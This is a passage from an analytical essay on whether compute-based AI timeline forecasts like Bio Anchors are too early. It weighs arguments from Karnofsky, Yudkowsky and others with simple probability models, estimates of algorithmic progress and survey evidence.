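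A doubling of research speed does not show that the models have good judgement, since people could have made the important choices while AI did the rest faster. But dividing the work this way limits how much research can speed up. If only people can choose questions and interpret results, and this takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If it takes half their time, research can go at most twice as fast.

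## Whether missing breakthroughs would arrive in time

A compute-based forecast could still be right even if trial-and-error training never produces good research judgement, or some other ability that transformative AI needs, as long as researchers find another way to produce that ability before the forecast date. The objection therefore depends on its fourth premise, that nobody will find one in time.

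Karnofsky's main reply addressed this premise. He granted that AI might need fundamental advances, but Bio Anchors allowed decades for researchers to make them. The forecast would be too early only if AI scientists could not make the advances in that time, and he thought it hard to be confident that they couldn't. He also expected even moderate advances to bring money and talent into the field, and a lot of people to work on any single weakness that was holding up everything else.

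This reply gets weaker as the window gets shorter. Karnofsky compared the forty years to 2060 with the time since the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s, and noted that the eighty years to 2100 were longer than the whole history of programmable digital computers. Over fifteen years, he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach to appear. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes a passage in which Cotra made a similar point about her own forecast. She expected it to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, because a few years leave little time to build datasets and test systems. She thought that by about 2075 it would understate the chance, because somebody would probably have found an entirely different route.

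### Yudkowsky's either-or argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that the methods of 2020 would be enough, but in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) he argued that Cotra's date for AGI was probably too late whichever method succeeded. He thought AGI might come from neural networks much like those of the time, but then it would have to come early, probably before 2030. If those networks fell short, he thought thirty years was enough for big changes of approach in such an intensively researched field. He expected developers to find a cheaper route before anyone could afford the enormous training runs in Cotra's report.

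Yudkowsky argued, partly on economic grounds, that methods would change, because developers look for whatever gets them to the next milestone soonest and most cheaply. His example was "mixture of experts", a way of building a large network out of smaller parts. He was sure that some new idea would succeed, though he did not expect it to be this one. Developers have since used mixture of experts to build many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, so he was right that methods would change even though he misjudged his own example.

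Cotra's date is too early only if the present approach fails and so does every alternative that researchers try in the meantime. That seems unlikely over thirty years, but the failures could have a common cause. If nobody can find a way to score long-term research judgement, a new learning method that also depends on scores may do no better than the present one.

Yudkowsky also offers no way to predict when a new approach would arrive, and he doubts that anyone can. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed. He meant this as a criticism of Cotra, but it counts equally against the objection, because without a way to predict when a discovery will come, nobody can be confident that it will take more than thirty years.

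Karnofsky replied that he thought it was a mistake to confidently expect a new paradigm to be dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier researchers had changed approach more often because they were making less progress. That explanation is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because if researchers mostly change methods when the old ones stop working, a long period without a change may only show that the old ones still work.

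Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on other approaches while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies tried the proposals they already had, and then progress would resume. This assumes that one of the proposals would work.

### Why money may not produce ideas

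Money pays for researchers and computers, but the researchers may still not find the right idea. Roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 compute-based forecast illustrates this problem. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for around the same time. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but by 2010 researchers had still not built human-level AI, despite having had more than twenty years to find whatever was missing.

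Moravec's forecast is a good but imperfect precedent for the objection. He counted the computation needed to run a brain but not to train one. A machine performing 10^13 operations per second does about 3 × 10^20 in a year, about 300 times fewer than the largest training runs of 2019 and 2020 used. His date might therefore have been too early even with today's methods. AI research was also a small field then, so the case is weak evidence about a period when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

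Other well-funded fields have waited longer for breakthroughs. Governments have paid for research on fusion power since the 1950s, and no commercial power station runs on it. But AI experiments are much cheaper and faster. A fusion reactor takes years to build, while an AI researcher can often test a new idea on a small neural network within days.

Small experiments can mislead, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much computation better training methods had saved over about a decade. The saving could be as little as 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, but was about 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a 2023-sized budget. Most of the larger saving came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. A researcher who compared the two on a small budget could easily have underrated the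 transformer. The next breakthrough may also look unimpressive until someone pays to test it at large scale, and most companies that could afford to do so have existing products to improve by other means.

Some investors are funding alternatives to current methods. LeCun's company is building world models, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start his own research company. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a suspected weakness attracts money and talent, but it can't show that researchers will fix the weakness.

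### A model of random arrivals

A simple model makes it easier to see how much the length of the window matters. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average rate of one per decade, and one arrival doesn't change the chance of another. The expected number in T years is m = T/10, and the chance of exactly k breakthroughs is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Over thirty years m is 3, so the chance of no breakthrough at all is e^(−3), or 5%.

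| Time available | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 30 years | 95% | 80% | 58% |

If the methods of 2020 lacked one important idea, a forecast for 2052 left plenty of time to find it. Even if they lacked three, researchers would more likely than not have found them all by then. A forecast made now for about 2031 leaves only five years. On these assumptions, the chance that researchers will not find what is missing in time is 61% if AI still needs one breakthrough and 91% if it needs two.

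The rate of one breakthrough per decade is a guess, but history somewhat supports it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the landmark discoveries that led to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. That is about one every twelve years.

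However, these discoveries are spread very unevenly. At a steady average rate of one per decade, only about 1.4% of the gaps between discoveries would be at least as long as the 43 years between 1967 and 2010. The rate has probably risen as computers and budgets have grown, which makes one per decade look cautious. But the list was compiled in hindsight, and it gives training on human feedback the same weight as the invention of neural networks, which was surely a much bigger step.

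The model also counts every breakthrough, while the objection is about the particular one that AI lacks. If one breakthrough in three is the kind AI needs, that kind arrives once every thirty years on average. The chance of getting one within thirty years then falls from 95% to 63%, and within five years from 39% to 15%. If AI needs two particular discoveries, each arriving at that slower rate, the chance of having both within thirty years is 40%.

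Nobody knows how long a missing breakthrough will take. Someone who thinks rates of one per decade and one per century are equally likely should put the chance of a breakthrough within thirty years at about 61%, the average of 95% for the faster rate and 26% for the slower. Allowing thirty years is therefore a strong answer to critics who think the missing idea is of ordinary difficulty, but a weaker one to those who suspect it is exceptionally hard.

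A discovery also takes time to put to use. If that takes five years, a 30-year window leaves 25 years for the discovery itself, and the chance of at least one discovery falls only slightly, to 92%. A five-year window would leave no time for a discovery. Alexander thinks the delay would be shorter now, because developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres already exist. He is probably right about the hardware, but a method that learned from robots or laboratory work might still need years of new data.

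Alexander estimates the wait differently, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. It treats the age of something as a guide to how much longer it will last. If an approach has led for T years, the chance that something equally important arrives within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there is a 50% chance of an equally big advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as that one within about five years. Alexander concludes that even people who consider language models a dead end should take the possibility of AGI in the early 2030s seriously.

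Over the 26 years to 2052, the same rule gives a 74% chance of another advance as big as the transformer, a 62% chance of one as big as deep learning, and a 27% chance of one as basic as neural networks, which are about seventy years old. So a critic's confidence that the forecasts are too early should depend heavily on how much of current AI they think must be replaced. LeCun would keep neural networks and deep learning, so on this rule he has little reason to expect a delay beyond the 2050s.

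Lindy's Law does not account for what researchers are doing. Later discoveries may be harder because people make the easy ones first. Alexander replies that a growing number of researchers usually makes up for this, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. He expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies, particularly once AI systems contribute to the search.

### Whether AI speeds up the search

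If AI doubled the rate of breakthroughs, the chance of at least one in five years would rise from 39% to 63%, the same as in ten years without the speedup. If AI made discovery ten times faster, five years would be equivalent to fifty, and the chance of at least three breakthroughs would be 88%. The case for dates around 2030 depends a good deal on how much AI speeds up discovery.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

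None of this measures how often researchers have fundamentally new ideas. An agent that writes code and runs experiments lets them test ideas faster, which helps most when they already have good ones. AI can sometimes supply the idea too. A Claude model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm without human input. But researchers can verify such an algorithm by checking its proof, whereas developers may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether a new AI method works.

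If the missing ability is research judgement, people have to supply that judgement while they look for the breakthrough that would give it to AI. AI can still speed up their work, but only the parts it can already do.

### How quickly the methods improved

Cotra's assumptions can now be compared with six years of results. Her halving times imply that methods improve by about 22% to 41% a year, which Alexander puts at roughly 30%. By the Epoch AI estimates he uses, the actual rate was about 200% a year, which means that methods became three times as efficient each year. Over a decade, rates of 30% and 200% would compound to gains of about 14-fold and 59,000-fold.

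The image-recognition study that Cotra started from covered just six networks, and its result amounts to an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, in part because transformative AI might need advances on several somewhat separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. But even 68% was far too low for language models. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on the image task, while the hardest tasks in AI left much more room.

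Later estimates are mostly higher than Cotra's, but they disagree with each other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability and separates the effect of computation from the effect of better methods. In outline, it treats a model's capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training computation and b is the quality of the methods. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, a year of better methods is worth as much as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the estimates for three separate families of models ranged from 1 to 50, and 1 would mean no progress at all. When the researchers looked only at models with the best methods of their time, the central figure rose to nine.

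Algorithmic progress is hard to measure partly because outsiders must guess how much computation each model used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan thought algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. If outsiders overestimate computation mainly for recent models, they attribute to computation some gains that came from better methods, and so underestimate algorithmic progress.

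Companies with better methods may also use more computation, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate statistically. The transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so no single rate of progress applies to both small and large training runs. For very small runs, the estimated gain is 20-fold over ten years, or about 35% a year, which is close to what Cotra assumed.

The history of these gains also makes it harder to separate steady progress from breakthroughs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured improvement at 2023 budgets, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers. That change contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7, and several smaller innovations together contributed 2.6. Without the transformer, the gain would have been about tenfold in a decade, or 25% a year.

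This supports an argument Yudkowsky made in 2021. He wrote that if progress were as smooth as Cotra assumed, somebody using only techniques from before the transformer should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. He found that hard to believe, and the factor of 352 at a larger scale suggests he was right to doubt it. The recent rate of algorithmic progress, 200% a year, may already rely on occasional discoveries as important as the transformer, so a critic who expects no more of them should also expect that rate to slow. This conclusion is uncertain because the study covers only pretraining, not gains from reinforcement learning.

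### The corrected forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses John Crox's 2025 review to work out how far the forecasters had missed. Crox examined a version of the forecast by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and a threefold gain in efficiency.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but this may be a mistake, since he gives the same figure for the actual growth in physical computation. Cotra assumed long-run yearly growth factors of 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and 1.3 for methods, which multiply to only about 2.4. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's version. Cotra and Davidson therefore probably underestimated the growth by more than Alexander reports.

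Raising the growth rate from 2.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year moves the date in the earlier rough calculation from 2044 to 2032. The 2032 date is somewhat too early, because spending on a single training run can't multiply for long before it reaches Cotra's ceiling.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement but added the effect on research as AI automates more of the work of improving hardware and software. Alexander reports that this moved the median from Cotra's 2053 to 2043, and that Crox's corrected inputs moved it to 2030.

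In Crox's calculation, correcting the growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also had to estimate how much of AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. His central estimate was 2.5%, though he acknowledged that such estimates were hard to base on evidence.

By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued around then that her model was overconfident. It used fixed rates for falling prices and improving methods, so it ignored the chance that these rates were badly wrong. As a result, Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

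So far, errors in the inputs to Bio Anchors have made its forecast too late, rather than too early as the objection alleges. This does not refute the objection, because better estimates of how fast computation grows don't show whether computation is enough. Open Philanthropy explains that in Davidson's framework, developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current approaches rather than discovering new ones. The corrected date of 2030 rests on this assumption, which critics dispute.

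The correction even helps the critics in one respect, because it removes most of the time researchers had to find missing ideas. Rejecting Cotra's 2052 date meant believing that researchers would fail for 32 years, while rejecting a 2030 date only requires believing that they will fail for about four more. If breakthroughs come once per decade on average, the chance of none in four years is 67%.

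It is also uncertain whether correcting one input repairs the forecast. Cotra judged how far the methods of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have little to do with AI and would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

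This matters more when progress is fast. Suppose it's unclear whether an estimate applies to the methods of 2000 or those of 2020. If methods improve 30% a year, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 190, which is modest for this forecast, but at 200% a year the factor is about 3.5 billion, or about nine years at the corrected growth rate. A date near 2030 may therefore look more precise than it is.

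### Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 are the best recent test of the fourth premise, but people disagree about what kind of advance they were. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander accepts that they changed the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish. But he doesn't think they were the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind, and he considers their effect small compared with the many orders of magnitude in Cotra's forecast. He concludes that Yudkowsky's either-or argument was basically right, and that deep learning is succeeding early. However, he includes the reasoning models in his list of landmark discoveries in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

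Training models to reason in written steps can reasonably be called a breakthrough, meaning a method that achieves what no practical amount of computation could achieve before. Years of larger training runs had barely raised scores on the first ARC-AGI test before o3 did well on it. There is a theoretical reason to expect such a jump, since a transformer that writes out its steps can probably solve kinds of problems that one answering immediately cannot. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that a much larger GPT-3, trained in the same way, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has really tested that prediction, because developers changed the training.

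On the other hand, developers built the reasoning models by combining and scaling up methods they already had, even though the result looks like a breakthrough in what AI could do. Cotra had described reinforcement learning on top of pretraining in 2020, and by 2022 researchers were getting better answers from language models by asking them to write out their steps. Yue and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning often brought out answers that the original models could occasionally reach.

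If reasoning models count as a breakthrough, their arrival only about four years after Bio Anchors makes a very low rate of discovery less plausible. The chance of seeing a breakthrough within four years is 4% at a rate of one per century and 33% at one per decade. But a breakthrough that combines known methods is weak evidence of how long researchers would take to find something they don't yet have the methods to build, such as a way to train judgement without scores.

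If the reasoning models were ordinary progress, the second premise is weakened instead, because trial-and-error training went much further than its critics thought possible. The fourth premise becomes slightly stronger, because researchers would then have found nothing as important as the transformer since 2017, despite a huge increase in money and talent. Someone who still thinks language models lack something fundamental could reasonably doubt that anyone will find it by 2030.

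Reasoning models can't fully support both the claim that current methods are enough and the claim that new ones arrive quickly, though forecasters sometimes cite them for both. The more of the improvement forecasters credit to a new idea, the less it shows about what the methods of 2020 could have achieved with more computation.

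## How much weight the objection should carry in a forecast

Bio Anchors already gives the objection some weight. The weights on its six anchors add up to 90%, and the other 10% is Cotra's estimate of the chance that 2020 methods would need more computation than the evolution anchor allows. Anyone who finds the objection convincing has to decide how far to raise that 10%, and how likely researchers are to find better methods if those fall short.

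### Where the 10% comes from

Cotra thought 25% would also be defensible. She could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more, though she said she might be missing some arguments. She reasoned partly that training is probably far more efficient than natural selection, so it should not need more computation than evolution did.

She also doubted that experts could know a training run on the scale of the evolution anchor would fail. The anchor allows almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, enough to train a model more than a hundred million times larger than those of the time, on much more data than past trends would suggest. Most experts never think about training on that scale, so their pessimism about machine learning is compatible with the evolution anchor being right. This is a good reason not to be sure that the methods would fail.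 But nobody has seen such a run succeed either, so it is a weak reason to choose 10% over 25%.

Cotra was estimating whether the methods would work given "the requisite data and environments", so the 10% does not cover the important worry that nobody can arrange enough attempts with a usable score. A forecaster who takes that worry seriously needs a number above 10%.

Cotra was also more pessimistic than most critics about fundamentally new approaches. The critics Karnofsky described thought such an approach might succeed, but her calculation assumes there is no chance of one arriving this century, which she called "somewhat conservative".

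### How the weight changes the forecast

A simple formula separates the two judgements:

P(t) = (1 − p)F(t) + pG(t)

P(t) is the overall chance of transformative AI by year t, and p is the chance that the objection is right about current methods. F(t) is the chance of transformative AI by year t if those methods are good enough. G(t) is the chance if they aren't, in which case researchers must also find the missing ideas and make them work at an affordable price by year t.

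Bio Anchors gives a 50% chance by 2052, with p at 10% and G at zero. F must therefore be 50% divided by 0.9, or about 56%. The table shows the overall chance by 2052 for other values of p and G.

| p | G = 0% | G = 20% | G = 40% | G = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| 25% | 42% | 47% | 52% | 57% |
| 50% | 28% | 38% | 48% | 58% |

Raising p from 10% to 50% lowers the forecast by 22 percentage points if researchers have no chance of finding a replacement, but by only 6 if they have a 40% chance. The 40% is an illustration, but it matches the earlier estimate of the chance of finding two particular ideas within thirty years when each takes thirty years on average.

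How much p matters therefore depends on G. Each ten-point increase in p lowers the forecast by a tenth of the difference between F and G. If F and G are equal, the forecast is the same whether or not the objection is right about the methods. G could even be higher than F if the new approach needed much less compute than the old one, and then the objection would raise the forecast. People who discuss the objection usually argue about p, but for a forecast as distant as 2052 they would learn more by arguing about G.

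The same reasoning shows roughly how far the median date moves. With p at 25% and G at zero, the overall chance reaches 50% when Bio Anchors' own figure reaches 60%. Bio Anchors gives 50% in 2052 and 78% in 2100, and a straight line between them reaches 60% in about 2069. The median is probably somewhat earlier than that, because the probability rises more slowly later in the century. With p at 50% and G at zero, the chance by 2100 is only 43%, so the median falls after 2100. But if G is 40% in 2052 and still rising, the median stays within a few years of 2052 for either value of p.

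Cotra's 50% already includes a 10% chance that current methods fail. For someone who thinks the objection has a 25% chance of being right, the correct figure is therefore 42%, assuming that transformative AI can't arrive by the forecast date if those methods fail. Taking a quarter off the 50% would give 38%, which counts part of the objection twice.

### A forecast for the 2030s

The objection has more force against a nearer date, because researchers have less time to find what is missing. Correcting the inputs to the later version of Bio Anchors gives a median of about 2030, assuming current approaches are enough, so F is about 50% in that year. Suppose that F then rises to 70% by 2035 and 85% by 2045, and that a suitable breakthrough arrives once every thirty years on average. G is then roughly 10% in 2030, 25% in 2035 and 45% in 2045.

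| Year | F | G | Forecast with p = 25% | Forecast with p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| 2035 | 70% | 25% | 59% | 48% |
| 2045 | 85% | 45% | 75% | 65% |

The median moves from 2030 to about 2033 if p is 25%, and to about 2036 if p is 50%. The chance that transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2045 rises from 15% to 25% in the first case and 35% in the second. On these numbers, someone who accepts the objection should expect a moderate delay and a much larger chance of a very long one. The exact figures depend on guesses about F and G, but the pattern will be similar whenever F is high and G rises slowly.

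In this calculation, p refers to the methods of 2026, while Cotra's 10% referred to those of 2020. A critic who thinks the methods added since 2020 supplied part of what was missing should use a lower p now than they would have used then.

### What researchers say about scaling

Most AI researchers in one survey seemed to agree with the critics. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field along with a survey of 475 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The association's report, written by 24 researchers, describes current systems as weak at long-term planning, continual learning, remembering particular events and reasoning about causes.

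News reports differ about what the respondents rejected. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* describes it as "scaling up current AI approaches", while Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrows it to scaling up large language models. TechFinitive's broader version is closer to the objection, but it doesn't specify what counts as scaling. Stuart Russell, one of the report's authors, said that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. A respondent who agreed with him might have been thinking of bigger networks and more text, not the reasoning models that had only just appeared.

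The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. According to AAAI (2025), 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The report warns that the 31% were self-selected. If about 36% also answered the questions on AGI, the result comes from roughly 170 people, who may have been the ones with the strongest opinions.

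A larger problem for forecasters is that the scaling question concerns p, the chance that scaling fails, and doesn't ask about dates. A researcher could think scaling very unlikely to succeed and still expect a new approach within ten years. "Unlikely" also doesn't specify an exact probability. Suppose the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance of success on average, and everyone else gave it 70%. The average p would then be 68%. With F at 56% and G at 40%, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 would be 45%, only five points below Cotra's forecast. With G at zero, it would be 18%. So even taken at face value, the survey doesn't show whether its respondents disagreed much with Bio Anchors about dates.

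Cotra was also considering much more computation than most people probably have in mind when asked about scaling. A respondent who meant that models ten or a hundred times larger would not be enough was not disagreeing with her long-horizon or evolution anchors.

### Forecasters who expected very little

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. The superforecasters were far more sceptical than Cotra. When Hadshar ran Cotra's model with their inputs, the result was a 60% chance that the computation for transformative AI would be affordable by 2100. Yet the superforecasters gave a median chance of only 2.75% that economic growth would exceed 15% a year by 2100, compared with the experts' 19%. Growth of 15% is about half the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, so it should have been easier to reach.

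The superforecasters evidently expected some obstacle other than the price of computation, but it is hard to say what. They may have doubted that trial-and-error training would work, rejected the brain-based estimates, or expected the economy to change slowly even with very capable AI. If doubt about the methods were the whole explanation, p would have to be about 96%, with no chance of a replacement by 2100. Such confidence would need a much better argument for the second premise than anyone has given.

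Some of the superforecasters' predictions had also proved wrong by 2023. Hadshar found this striking because they were made after Cotra's and were about a nearer date.

### What happened to recent forecasts

Dated forecasts are more useful here than opinions about scaling because people can check them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that has collected such forecasts repeatedly since June 2025. Its first three surveys covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

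In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined that panel, later compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

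Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, by METR's measure, by the end of 2026. Models reached that level in April. Todd predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models had already scored 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

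The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the motion of fluids. Todd notes that formally validating the solution could take several years, but the researchers' median already looks more than 25 years too late. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

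Todd attributes this mistake to expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. This bears on the objection because he had given real weight to the idea that original reasoning was a separate ability that training might not produce, and doing so made his forecast worse.

Other errors had little to do with the objection. In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure between the faster trend and the slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the kind of curve he describes, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so scores that look flat for years can then rise quickly.

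Todd's comparison is also weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts are not independent. The same burst of progress raised both test scores and revenue, so one surprise could account for many of the misses. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This matters because a model can do very well on tests without transforming the economy.

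### How much the new evidence should change p

Suppose a forecaster started with p at 25%, and thinks the progress of 2025 and 2026 was three times as likely if current methods are enough as it was if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, p falls to

0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.75) = 10%

A critic can dispute the factor of three, because the right factor depends on which ability they had always thought was missing. If it was original mathematics, the factor should perhaps be much larger. If it was research judgement that no program can check, they would have expected excellent mathematics either way, so the factor is close to one and p hardly changes. Critics therefore need to say in advance what they think is missing. A critic who switches from mathematics to judgement after seeing the proofs can keep the same p, but no longer has the original reason for it.

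For the methods of 2026, 25% seems easier to defend than 10% or 50%. The 10% figure leaves out the difficulty of arranging attempts, which is still unsolved for much of research. The 50% figure was hard to defend even in 2020, according to Cotra, and models have since learned a lot of reasoning that critics thought beyond them. But this is a judgement, and someone who has watched models fail at planning research could reasonably choose a higher figure than 25%.

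### Shading the estimate

Karnofsky handled his doubts differently. He usually gives something a 60% to 65% chance if he would be mildly surprised for it not to happen. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI did not arrive by 2060, but he gave it only a 50% chance because he felt that such forecasts carry a burden of proof, which he called significant but not overwhelming.

If G is zero in the formula, lowering a forecast of 60% to 65% down to 50% gives the objection a weight of between 17% and 23%. That may be reasonable, but Karnofsky's 60% to 65% presumably already reflected some doubt about the methods, so lowering it for the burden of proof could count that doubt twice.

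Karnofsky thought the Bio Anchors forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, and he found the replies to the objection fairly convincing. But he kept his own dates close to the report's, partly because he preferred to err on the conservative side, toward later dates. By 2026, the errors in the report's inputs had turned out to push its dates later.

Whether an earlier or later date is more cautious depends on what the forecast is for. The cautious assumption is a later date for an investor who would lose money if AI took too long, and an earlier one for a government that has to prepare laws and safety measures. It seems better to estimate the probability as accurately as possible first, then consider the consequences of being wrong when making the decision. Placing a burden of proof on one side mixes these two steps, and it is hard to know what evidence would be enough to meet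 it.

### Treating the forecast as a range

Karnofsky also argued against reading Bio Anchors as pinpointing a year. He wrote that climate models are meant to include every major influence on temperature, while Bio Anchors leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. He used it to work out which probabilities he could take seriously.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate in 2021 | Estimates he could sympathise with |
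|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

A forecaster can give the objection substantial weight and stay within these ranges. Suppose F is about 60% in 2060, roughly what Bio Anchors implies. A forecaster who gives the objection a 50% chance of being right (p = 50%) and sees no chance of a replacement (G = 0) gets 30%, still inside Karnofsky's range. If G is 20%, p would have to be almost 90% to bring the forecast below 25%, and if G is 25% or more, no value of p is high enough. A critic's forecast therefore falls below the range only if the critic is confident both that current methods will fail and that researchers will not replace them within forty years.

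Ranges can be wrong too, and a range doesn't protect against errors in a forecast if it depends on the same inputs. In 2021 Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. Five years later, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a debate in which most estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so many informed people are now above his upper limit. He had based his range on the same slow estimates of algorithmic progress that made the report's median too late.

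Putting the objection into the formula as a probability seems the most useful of these approaches, because a critic then has to state p and G separately, and new evidence can change one without the other. Karnofsky's ranges are a good check on the answer, especially for people who would otherwise argue about whether the median is 2050 or 2055, but they help less in deciding what to believe within the range.

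### Whether an uncertain forecast means AI is far off

An unreliable forecast can be too late as easily as too early, so its unreliability is no reason to assume that nothing much will happen. Some critics skip the calculations and conclude that advanced AI must be a long way off because a forecast built on guesses about brains and worms is very uncertain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this kind of reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy".

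More uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can make early arrival more likely in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 2052 with a standard deviation of 15 years. The chance of transformative AI by 2032 is then about 9%. If the forecaster widens the standard deviation to 25 years, that chance rises to about 21%. The chance that it arrives after 2072 rises by the same amount, and the median stays at 2052.

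The objection is better than this argument because it gives a specific reason to expect a later date, but there are also specific reasons to expect an earlier one. Karnofsky suggested that profitable AI products could attract investment, which would pay for better chips and methods and so lead to more profitable products. He thought Bio Anchors understated the chance of transformative AI by 2036 for this reason. Anyone who adjusts the forecast for the objection but leaves out such possibilities will get a date that is too late, even if they give the objection the right weight.

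Critics have a better case when the forecast date is close. If a forecast made at the end of 2026 has a median of 2030, AI can arrive at most about four years before the median but any number of years after it. Doubts about the forecast therefore add more to the late side than to the early side, so it makes sense to expect an average wait longer than the median. That still falls well short of showing that AI is far off. In the illustration for the 2030s, a forecaster who gave the objection a 50% chance of being right would still put a 65% probability on transformative AI by 2045.
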